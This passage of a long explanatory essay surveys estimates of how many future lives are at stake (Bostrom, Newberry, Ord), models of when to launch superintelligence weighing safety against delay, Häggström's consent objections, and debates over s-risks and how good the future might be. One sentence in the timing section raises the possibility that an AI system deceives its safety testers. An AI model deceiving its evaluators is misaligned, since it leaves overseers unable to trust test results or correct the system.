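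Newberry also estimates that 2 × 10^19 biological people could live in artificial habitats that use all of the Sun's light, which is two billion times Bostrom's biological figure for one star. Digital minds would raise the number by a further factor of only about 500,000. Someone who thinks that computers can't be conscious but accepts large space habitats should therefore reduce Bostrom's digital estimate by much less than a factor of 10^15.

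Bostrom's paper begins with a much larger estimate, at least 10^46 lives lost per century in the same supercluster. Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, derived it from the entropy the stars produce as they burn, turning concentrated energy into scattered light that can no longer do useful work. Physics sets a minimum energy for processing a bit of information, so he calculated how much processing the wasted energy could have powered. He assumed 10% efficiency and computers about as cold as the radiation left over from the Big Bang, then divided the result by Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of a human being.

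Bostrom preferred not to use this figure as a lower bound, because it assumes that a civilization could use all the lost entropy productively, and no known technology comes close to that. His own estimate relies on designs that someone has at least outlined. Ćirković had in fact allowed for 90% of the energy going to waste, but that is only a factor of ten, and the two estimates differ by a factor of 10^8. Ćirković also presented the number of observers as a maximum, since advanced beings might merge into a few collective minds.

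### Later totals

The 2003 figures are for the lives that would be lost through a century of delay, while later estimates usually give a total for the whole future. In a 2013 paper on preventing existential risk, Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support 10^16 more lives, and that the accessible universe could support about 10^52 if most minds run on computers.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave higher estimates. For biological people, he took about 10^20 reachable stars and assumed that one in ten has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, that gives 10^35 lives. For digital minds, he assumed 10^47 operations per second at each star for 10^18 seconds (about 30 billion years), or 10^85 operations in total. Simulating one brain for a century takes about 10^27 operations, which gives 10^58 lives.

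| Estimate | Main assumptions | Total lives |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry, Earth only | 11 billion people per century for a million years | 10^14 |
| Bostrom 2013, Earth only | A billion people for a billion years | 10^16 |
| Newberry, Solar System | 2 × 10^19 people in habitats around the Sun for 2.5 billion years | 10^27 |
| Bostrom 2014, biological | 10^20 stars, one in ten with a billion people for a billion years | 10^35 |
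| Newberry, affectable universe, biological | 10^35 people per century for 10^10 centuries | 10^45 |
| Bostrom 2013, digital | Accessible universe, minds mainly on computers | 10^52 |
| Newberry, affectable universe, digital | 1% of starlight, 20 watts per mind | 10^54 |
| Bostrom 2014, digital | 10^20 stars, 10^47 operations per second at each | 10^58 |
| Newberry, expected number | Average over all scenarios, weighted by probability | 10^30 |

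Bostrom's estimate of possible digital lives grew from 10^38 in 2003 to 10^58 in 2014, mostly because he counted more stars and a longer period. Including every reachable star multiplied the estimate by 10^7, and counting the whole time the stars burn, instead of one century, multiplied it by another 3 × 10^8. Assuming a more efficient computer added a factor of 10^5. He also assumed that each mind needs ten times as much computing power as before, which divided the total by ten.

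Newberry's 10^30 is the only figure in the table that accounts for how likely each future is, but it is hard to reconcile with the scenarios it is supposed to average. Newberry estimates 10^35 lives if humanity settles the Milky Way, so a 1% chance of doing that adds 10^33 expected lives, a thousand times the overall estimate. The galaxy estimate also seems to contain an error. With 2 × 10^19 people per star and 10^11 stars, the Milky Way could hold 2 × 10^30 people at a time, but Newberry gives 10^25. Correcting this would raise the biological estimates for the galaxy and the affectable universe by a factor of about 10^5.

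Newberry's example for sceptics errs in the other direction. It assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. Newberry gives the result as 10^28 lives, but multiplying the inputs gives about 10^23. Newberry describes the report as a working draft that likely contains errors. The estimate of 10^14 lives on Earth, which Greaves and MacAskill also use, is much more secure.

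### Which assumptions matter most

The next table takes Bostrom's 10^58 as its starting point and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a billion years later | 20% fewer | 8 × 10^57 |
| Launch coasting probes at 50% of light speed instead of 99% | Divide by 36 | 3 × 10^56 |
| Last a million years instead of 30 billion | Divide by 30,000 | 3 × 10^53 |
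| Use the computer assumed in 2003 | Divide by 10^5 | 10^53 |
| Settle only the Milky Way | Divide by 10^9 | 10^49 |
| No digital minds, but habitats that use all the starlight | Divide by 10^10 | 10^48 |
| Stay at the Sun | Divide by 10^20 | 10^38 |
| No digital minds, and people only on planets | Divide by 10^23 | 10^35 |
| Wait until the universe is as cold as possible | Multiply by up to 10^30 | 10^88 |

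Physicists can say most about the probes' speed and departure date, but these hardly affect the total number of lives. The total depends far more on whether anyone leaves the Solar System, whether minds can run on computers, and whether waiting for a colder universe would bring any benefit. With neither space settlement nor digital minds, the estimate is Bostrom's 10^16 lives on Earth.

### Waiting for a colder universe

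The least energy a computer can use to erase a bit is proportional to its temperature. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and this radiation cools as space expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years it will be a trillion times colder, so the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits. The cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, at around 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, because the accelerating expansion produces faint radiation. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested in 2017 that an advanced civilization might therefore store its resources and wait.

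Bennett and colleagues objected in 2019 that a computer can transfer its waste entropy to matter that is still far from equilibrium, instead of heating empty space. There is plenty of such matter today, and waiting doesn't improve the transfer. If they are right, most of the factor of 10^30 disappears. Even without this objection, Ord regards the gain as an upper bound, because each erased bit would warm the machine, which would then need a long time to cool, and because it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures.

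Ord also gives a reason to doubt that much usable energy is lost while stars burn. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilization that could harness that energy would lose very little by arriving after some of the stars had burned out. Bostrom treats starlight as the main resource in his estimate of 10^29 lives per second, so on Ord's assumptions the estimate greatly exaggerates the share of the future lost with each second of delay. Delay would still put some galaxies out of reach as the universe expands.

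### Would digital minds count as lives?

Dividing the available computation by the amount one brain needs gives the number of human brains a civilization could simulate, but it doesn't show whether those simulations would be conscious. Newberry cites surveys in which most machine-learning researchers expected AI to match human abilities eventually, but concedes that such systems need not be people in the moral sense. The surveys were about what machines will be able to do, so they are weak evidence about whether machines will feel anything. Greaves and MacAskill rely on theories in philosophy of mind, which are more relevant but disputed. Integrated information theory, for instance, ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, and its proponents conclude that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a brain perfectly.

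Ordinary doubt about whether digital minds would be conscious makes little difference to an expected-value calculation. A 10% chance that they are conscious reduces 10^58 lives to 10^57 expected lives. The chance would have to be about 1 in 10 billion before the expected number of digital lives fell to the number of biological lives in space habitats. Few people could defend a probability that low, but it is odd that a question nobody knows how to answer has so little effect on the result.

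Another problem is that Newberry assumes the unit of measurement, a "human-life-equivalent", will still be morally meaningful after billions of years. A civilization might prefer to build one enormous mind around each star, as Bradbury imagined for his Matrioshka brains. That would be a tiny population if we count individuals, but whether it would also contain much less welfare depends on how welfare grows with the size of a mind, which nobody knows. Similarly, if a computer runs exactly the same happy life a billion times, it isn't obvious that this is a billion times as good as running it once.

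### Other civilizations

All the totals above assume that the rest of the reachable universe is empty, which Armstrong and Sandberg's paper gives some reason to question. If settling other galaxies is as easy as they calculate, older civilizations could have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg count more than 2.5 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now, but we see no sign of any. Civilizations may be extremely rare, which would leave plenty of room for us. They may also tend to destroy themselves before they spread, or intergalactic settlement may be much harder than the calculation suggests.

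Robin Hanson and three colleagues offered a different explanation in 2021. Humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, given how long many stars will keep shining. They suggested that "grabby" civilizations will before long fill most of space and prevent new ones from arising there, so a species like ours could only appear early. On this view, our descendants would reach other civilizations' borders long before the limit set by cosmic expansion.

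To see how much this could matter, suppose that expanding civilizations start at the same time, about a billion light years apart, and all grow at the same speed. Each ends up with a region about half a billion light years in radius. At Ord's density of galaxies, that region would contain roughly half a million galaxies, compared with 20 billion in the whole affectable universe, so any estimate based on the whole would fall by a factor of about 36,000.

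We might not get much warning of another expanding civilization. Ord points out that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light will already have come half of the way to us by the time its first light arrives. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) found that almost any plausible sighting of such a civilization would mean some limit on our own expansion, and that even an extreme distance would loosen that limit surprisingly little.

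Neighbours would also change how much would be lost if humanity died out. The galaxies we might have settled would stay empty if we were alone, but in a crowded universe other civilizations would eventually take many of them, and their lives count on the total view as much as ours do. For those galaxies, the loss from extinction would be only the difference between how well the others use them and how well we would have. Barnett makes a similar point about AI successors, where the loss depends on how good their future would be compared with ours.

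## Why the argument favours safety over speed, and when it does not

Bostrom argued in 2003 against prioritizing faster technological progress, even though he estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^29 potential lives. On that estimate, research that brought settlement forward by one second would make room for far more people than charities have ever saved. But on the same assumptions, whether settlement happens matters far more than when.

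### What a percentage point is worth

Suppose that a civilization can use its resources until a fixed date T years from now, that each of those years is equally valuable, and that the chance of getting there is p. The expected value of the future is then p × T. If a delay of d years allows precautions that raise the chance by Δp, the expected value becomes (p + Δp) × (T − d). The delay is worth accepting as long as this is no less than p × T, so the longest acceptable delay is:

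- d = T × Δp ÷ (p + Δp)

For a future of a billion years, raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years", and the figure does rise if the starting chance is lower. At 50%, one more percentage point is worth about 20 million years. (If the only cost of delay were the yearly loss of reachable galaxies, it would be worth longer still.)

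The number of people alive at any one time cancels out of this calculation. Someone who rejects digital minds and divides Bostrom's population by 10^15 gets the same answer, because the losses from delay and extinction shrink by the same factor. Only the length of the future matters, and it doesn't have to be astronomically long. Even if humanity could expect just a million years on Earth, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10,000 years.

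With a billion years at stake, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of settlement by more than one in a hundred million. Nobody could measure a change that small, but Bostrom concluded that almost any effect on the probability of settlement matters more than the effect on its date. He therefore advised utilitarians to minimize existential risk rather than maximize the speed of progress.

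The result depends on the total view, on which a good life that begins in ten million years fully makes up for one that never begins today. It also depends on not discounting future value. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay takes 1% off the value of everything that follows, so a percentage point of safety is worth about one year of delay.

### When waiting is dangerous too

Waiting for safer AI leaves a civilization exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that might destroy it in the meantime, whereas the argument so far has counted only the lost time. A capable AI might help with these dangers, which was Bostrom's own reason in 2002 for wanting superintelligence early.

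In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs these background risks against the risk of the launch itself. In that model, waiting is worthwhile until the proportional yearly gain in safety falls to the yearly background risk. For example, if other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, another year of safety work is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good launch by more than about 0.1%. Bostrom also cites a 2020 paper in which Aschenbrenner argues that faster economic growth could improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raises the danger at first, because richer societies would spend more on safety.

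On the total view, moving faster can be right only if it reduces the overall risk of failure. The lives that would begin sooner add little reason to hurry.

### If only people now alive count

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do if some people alive today might survive to enjoy the settlement of space. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of that below 1%. Superintelligence might arrive within our lifetimes, or researchers might learn to stop ageing, and forecasts of technology are too unreliable to rule either out.

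How much present people would gain is less clear. Bostrom remarked that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, so extra resources may soon stop improving people's lives. But future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear point at which more of these would stop mattering. If there is no such point, even a 1% chance of living to see that future is enormously valuable to someone alive today.

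People alive today would lose their chance to benefit from advanced future technology if humanity died out or if they died of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed, while on the total view safety takes priority whenever the two conflict.

A year's delay uses up a billionth of a billion-year future. But if only present people count, and they have an average of 40 years left, a year's delay means that roughly one in 40 of them miss that future. With T set to 40 instead of a billion in the formula above, a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies a delay of about five months.

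### The 2026 calculation

In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. He rejects the common comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

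The simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. That gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

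- (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the tolerable risk would be 33%, or 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good.

Few people think the choice is now or never, so the next model lets safety research reduce the risk while the world waits. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m1 the rate afterwards (1/1,400), x the risk if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which research lowers that risk. The expected remaining years of life for a launch at time t are:

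- E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − x·e^(−r·t)) ÷ m1

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the share of them still alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400. E(t) is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r), or immediately if it is already lower. These are the delays that result:

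| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Launching immediately is often best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch when it reaches 19%. Waiting another year would reduce it by about two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the deaths during that year.

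The model exaggerates how many people would die, at least at first. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom must assume that 2.5% of people die every year, which is about 200 million. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or 0.8%, because most people alive today are not yet old. With the actual death rate, launching immediately makes sense only if the risk is below about 6%, not 19%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the correction weakens the case for launching immediately more than it weakens the case against waiting several decades.

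### Discounting, quality of life and a late pause

The advice also depends on how people value their own future years. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the table is zero. If people discount future years at 3%, the centuries they might gain are worth much less to them, and the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is again best. Bostrom points out that discounting can work in either direction, since impatient people also dislike waiting for a better life.

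Making life after the launch a thousand times better has little further effect, because the main concern is already to reach it. At a 3% discount rate, with risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above 34%. Risk aversion also delays the launch somewhat. Bostrom includes it because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

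Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more elaborate model, in which safety research speeds up sharply once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He supposes that progress is very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slows down. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to get a system ready quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause would depend on what researchers found in tests.

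But most of the case for hurrying through the earlier stage depends on the assumption that the burst of progress will happen. If the system can deceive its testers, as some researchers fear, their results could be least reliable during the months when they are supposed to learn the most.

Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the impersonal analysis, which would include future generations, to later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including digital minds with moral status, aliens and infinite ethics. His models include no outcome worse than death, such as permanent enslavement. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and discredit later pauses, push development into secret military programmes, or become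 a permanent ban.

### Häggström's objections

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects first to Bostrom's choice of subject. Bostrom helped to found longtermism by writing about the vast number of people who might live in the future. Now, with superintelligence perhaps a few years away, he has published an analysis that ignores those people and left them for a later one. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, meaning that Bostrom can promote a bold conclusion and retreat to a modest one when challenged. He also fears how policymakers will use the paper, as he did with an earlier calculation of Bostrom's.

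He correctly notes that the paper's best policy is sometimes to launch immediately at a 95% risk of doom, but under Bostrom's formula this happens only when safety research makes practically no progress.

Häggström's second objection is that the models measure how long and how well people live, not what they want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and that many of them care about what happens after they die. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only for relatives and friends who are already alive. He suggests that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's wish to save their grandparents. Overriding people's refusal on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism, which Häggström is not willing to accept at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

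The third objection is about consent, which Häggström had already discussed in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas the heads of AI companies, Häggström argues, are taking risks with eight billion lives and have asked almost nobody.

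He admits that the medical rule of informed consent does not transfer easily. If every person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and without a veto some people bear the risk against their will. So he asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he distinguishes less carefully between individual and collective consent, but he similarly demands the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

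Bostrom's own results strengthen this objection. He acknowledges that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. By his formula, if risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left should launch when it reaches 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is 13%. A surgeon operates on one patient, who can decline, whereas a launch at any date imposes some people's preferred gamble on everyone else.

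Häggström has come to see longtermism as "an impractical detour" when AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030, and he makes his case without relying on future generations. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, since 35 releases at 2% each would make extinction more likely than not.

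### Bostrom's answers and his defenders

Readers raised many of the same points in online discussion of the paper, and Bostrom answered some of them. He said that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He treats it as one party in a "moral parliament", a way of weighing several moral theories at once, and thinks it useful to work out what each theory recommends. He pointed out that his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave. He replied to the objection about consent that analysing the trade-offs does not settle who should decide, and compared the analysis to the odds a patient may want to know before choosing. He conceded that people might well quote the paper misleadingly.

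One critic objected that the paper often states conclusions without the conditions they depend on. The abstract, for example, opens with the unqualified claim that developing superintelligence is not like Russian roulette, which is true only on certain moral assumptions. The complaint about the writing is fair, although the subtitle does specify "existing people". The critic also argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality.

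Bostrom's defenders replied that he had named a harm that people worried about AI prefer not to mention. If a pause delays a cure for Alzheimer's disease, people will die of it, including readers' own parents. One defender rejected any theory on which 10^23 potential people make everyone alive count for almost nothing. He also argued that most people, judging by how they save, vote and plan their families, care far more about living relatives than about distant descendants. This is probably true, but it shows only that people give future generations less weight, not zero weight as in the models.

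Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence. The omission matters because the case for haste is strongest if superintelligence is the only way for people now alive to escape old age. Bostrom agreed that medical progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow so far.

### The same risk under different assumptions

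To compare the two views directly, take a launch that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone today. The total-view rows of this table assume a billion-year future and a successful launch that ends all other existential risk:

| Whose lives count | Best delay if risk falls 1% a year | If risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present people, who would live 1,400 years after success | None | 9 years |
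| Present people, who would live 60 years after success | 74 years | 20 years |
| Everyone, with other existential risks of 0.1% a year | 170 years | 38 years |
| Everyone, with no other existential risks | 1,500 years | 170 years |

The longest delays are unrealistic, since no research programme makes steady progress for centuries. But the first and last rows describe the same technology with the same dangers, and in the slow-progress case the recommended wait ranges from zero to 1,500 years. The second row shows that counting only present people does not justify haste unless they also stand to gain centuries of life, which is a transhumanist hope.

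Many people hold neither view in its pure form. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested assuming that present people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that sacrifice allows a delay of about 20 years instead of 9, which reduces the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

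## How good the future is assumed to be

The estimates in the last two sections are based on the assumption that future lives are worth living. On the total view, if their average welfare were even slightly below zero, preventing extinction would be a terrible mistake, because 10^52 such lives would add up to an astronomical loss. Assuming a larger future doesn't help, because more lives scale up a negative total just as much as a positive one.

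The argument needs only a positive average. Its size matters much less, because multiplying or dividing a number like 10^52 by a thousand makes little difference. Many of the people who developed the argument nevertheless hoped the average would be far above zero.

### Why posthuman lives might be better

In "Transhumanist Values" (2005), Bostrom compares us to chimpanzees, who have no idea what they are missing without philosophy or human friendships. He suspects that we are equally ignorant of what greater minds could enjoy. He also uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is valuable to you if you would want to want it if you were fully acquainted with it. On this theory, some things might already be valuable to us even though our brains are too limited to become acquainted with them.

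*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) is written as a letter from a posthuman to a present-day reader. The posthuman asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life, and explains that such moments fade because "we are not built for lasting bliss". He proposes three changes to fix this: ending ageing and eventually moving minds to something more durable than flesh, expanding the mind's abilities, and redesigning the brain's capacity for pleasure. He also warns that careless changes could do harm, because emotions have functions, and that the pursuit of utopia may bring out the worst in people.

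Ord also starts from people's best moments in the last chapter of *The Precipice* (2020). He notes that other animals have senses we lack, such as echolocation, and thinks it would be strange if one species of ape had come anywhere near the best possible life after a few hundred thousand years. He is more cautious than Bostrom about changing human nature, but he thinks keeping humanity as it is forever might waste most of its potential.

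One common objection is that such a life would be boring. In a passage from his January 2009 "Fun Theory" essays, quoted in Alignment Forum's *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky worried that people would not work for a future that nobody could imagine wanting to live in. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), he advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day after people have got used to it. An end to work sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but may be less fun two months later. His answer to boredom is that learning uses up challenges, but greater intelligence opens new ones. People can enjoy many things that a chimpanzee can't, so minds that keep growing might never run out of new things to enjoy.

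In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where technology can do everything people now have to do themselves. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander points out that such a civilization could easily give people the feeling of meaning, but the worry is that the feeling would be mistaken. Part of Bostrom's answer is that people can set themselves or each other goals that rule out shortcuts, just as climbers choose not to take a helicopter to the summit.

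These writers argue that very good lives are possible. In "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Bostrom defends the claims that some posthuman ways of living would be extremely worthwhile and that it could be good for human beings to become posthuman. Both claims could be true even if most posthumans turned out to be miserable, so an expected-value calculation also has to include the probability of that outcome.

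### When survival counts as a catastrophe

Transhumanist hopes affect the definition of existential risk more than the calculation of how much is at stake. Under Bostrom's 2002 classification, even a humanity that stays healthy, free and contented for a billion years has suffered an existential catastrophe if it never becomes posthuman.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in 2021 that the study of existential risk should not rest on an ideal that only a small minority of people share. The choice of ideal also affects the probabilities, since two people who agree about what is likely to happen can give different estimates of existential risk if they disagree about whether a given future would be a success or a failure.

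Bostrom's later definitions depend less on this ideal. In *The Future of Humanity*, he uses "posthuman condition" for a level of technological or economic development, which doesn't require any change to human nature. A population of more than a trillion would qualify. He also warns against assuming that more technology makes things better. In his 2013 paper on preventing existential risk, humanity fails if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. He recommends keeping humanity's options open because our present ideas about value may be confused.

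Advocates can go further and define potential as the range of good futures still open to us. By that definition, humanity loses no potential if it decides to stay biological after a free debate and can change its mind later, but it does if its rulers forbid the debate forever. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, MacAskill (2025) proposes a similar goal called "viatopia", a state from which society can find its way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions.

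Even keeping the option of settlement open is not fully neutral, because it goes against the wishes of anyone who wants settlement permanently ruled out. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse note that some environmentalists, and some people who care most about suffering, might want most of the reachable universe to remain a nature preserve forever. Others would regard such a preserve as the loss of almost everything. But the neutral reading lets people worry about lost potential without first agreeing that humanity should become posthuman.

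### Suffering on an astronomical scale

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, where many would starve or be eaten. A dictator might rule many star systems, or people might create digital minds for work or research and ignore their pain. If a computer around one star can run 10^25 happy minds, it can presumably run as many miserable ones.

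To see how much suffering would make a future worse than nothing, suppose that some lives are happy, the rest are miserable to the same degree, and suffering counts w times as much as happiness. If x is the share of miserable lives, the future has positive value when:

- 1 − x > w × x, or equivalently x < 1 ÷ (1 + w)

If suffering and happiness count equally, up to half of the lives can be miserable before the bad outweighs the good. MacAskill's draft estimate, which allows for uncertainty between moral views, is that bad things deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones, which would lower the limit to between 20% and 9%. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Magnus Vinding questions whether any amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. If it can't, a large future will almost certainly contain suffering that outweighs all its benefits.

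MacAskill assumes that the future will be good on average. He expects people to miss chances to create happiness more often than they create suffering, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He may be right, but one reason for doubt is that the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare so far, as he and Moorhouse think.

### Torres and Ćirković on space settlement

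In the journal *Futures* in 2018, Émile Torres argued that settling space would probably lead to endless conflict. Settlers would develop into many posthuman species with different minds, religions and politics. They would have terrible weapons and no good way to build trust, because messages between them could take thousands of years. A government can keep the peace on Earth, but none could police a galaxy, because its orders could travel no faster than light. Torres concluded that we should delay settlement or give it up.

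Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that planners should consider s-risks but rejects almost everything else. Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy galaxies, and Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. This is a good answer to that example, but weapons that could destroy a planet would be enough to make neighbours fear each other.

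He also argues that aggression comes from natural selection, which posthumans will have left behind. But elsewhere in the paper he argues that beings with absurd goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would lose out to beings that build spaceships and fill the universe with their own values. This competition is also natural selection, and it favours whoever expands most effectively.

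His points about distance are more persuasive. Messages within the Solar System take only minutes or hours, so Torres's argument hardly applies to a colony on Mars. Interstellar attackers would need enormous resources, and defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. The attackers could also use billions of undefended stars instead. If he is right, wars between stars would be rare, but it would also be very hard for outsiders to rescue the victims of a regime that tortured its own population.

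Ćirković thinks Torres's reasoning would justify repression on Earth, since posthumans would also become diverse here and could attack each other more easily. Torres can reply that one planet can have a government. Torres had also imagined simulations full of suffering, and Ćirković answers that happy simulations would make up for them on even the most suffering-averse moral theories. But on the strictest of these theories, happiness cannot compensate for suffering.

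Leaving space unsettled might not reduce suffering, because aliens may settle it instead and cause more suffering than we would. MacAskill thinks that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization eventually. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our region if nobody from Earth did. So someone who wants to reduce suffering should compare our descendants with whoever might replace them, and it is hard to know which would cause more.

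Ćirković adds that people who stayed on Earth in a kind of zoo, surrounded by friendly aliens, would be victims of an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A footnote credits the researcher Seth Baum with the point that this outcome might be highly desirable if we stop judging it only by what humans achieve.

### Falling short of the best future

The *Better Futures* essays argue that a civilization could avoid extinction and still miss most of what it might have achieved. On their scale, a future is worth 10% of the best one if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. "Best" here means the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

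MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free and peaceful people, with hardly any animal suffering. On the total view, even this might be worth very little compared with the best future, because a whole galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times better. Such a society might also have equally serious flaws that no one notices, such as treating digital minds as property, or filling its computers with blissful minds when knowledge and friendship also matter.

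Their simple model multiplies five factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile, one that goes extremely well, scores 0.48, so the average future is worth about 7% as much. This result depends on multiplying the factors. If the model added them instead, a failure in one would remove at most a fifth of the maximum value.

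The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. This is a serious omission when s-risks are part of the question. The post also suggests that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one. On MacAskill's definition, the average could be that low only if some futures have negative value. One future in 10,000 is at least as good as the best feasible one, so if no futures were negative, the average would be at least one ten-thousandth of the best feasible future's value.

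In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future worth 1/100,000 of the best would be barren, since even our own world without any of its harm and pain might score very low. The authors admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive, because it can imply that a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed future that seems wonderful. They add that choosing the gamble might still be wrong.

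### Comparing survival with quality

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the average value of the future if we avoid it. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value is 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk would raise this to 10%, as would raising F to 12.5%. Raising F to 100% would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large as that from removing all risk.

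The table shows the effect of one more percentage point of S or F. The last two columns are in percentage points of the best feasible future's value:

| Chance of survival (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Gain from one more point of S | Gain from one more point of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 80% | −10% | −0.1 | 0.8 |

MacAskill considers the first row close to his own view and also finds the second reasonable. The third row favours work on survival because it assumes that AI will probably destroy us but that survivors would do well. In the fourth, the average future is bad, so raising the chance of survival makes things worse, while improving the quality of the future still helps. The number of lives in the best future affects both gains equally, so astronomical population estimates are no reason to prefer work on survival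 to work on quality.

MacAskill also thinks that a world in need of rescue is likely to have other problems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. A catastrophe we prevent would then have a 95% chance of being in the badly run world. The futures we save would be worth 1.9% on average, compared with 10% across both worlds, so each percentage point of survival is worth about a fifth as much as the 10% average suggests. In a very badly run world, the future could be worse than extinction.

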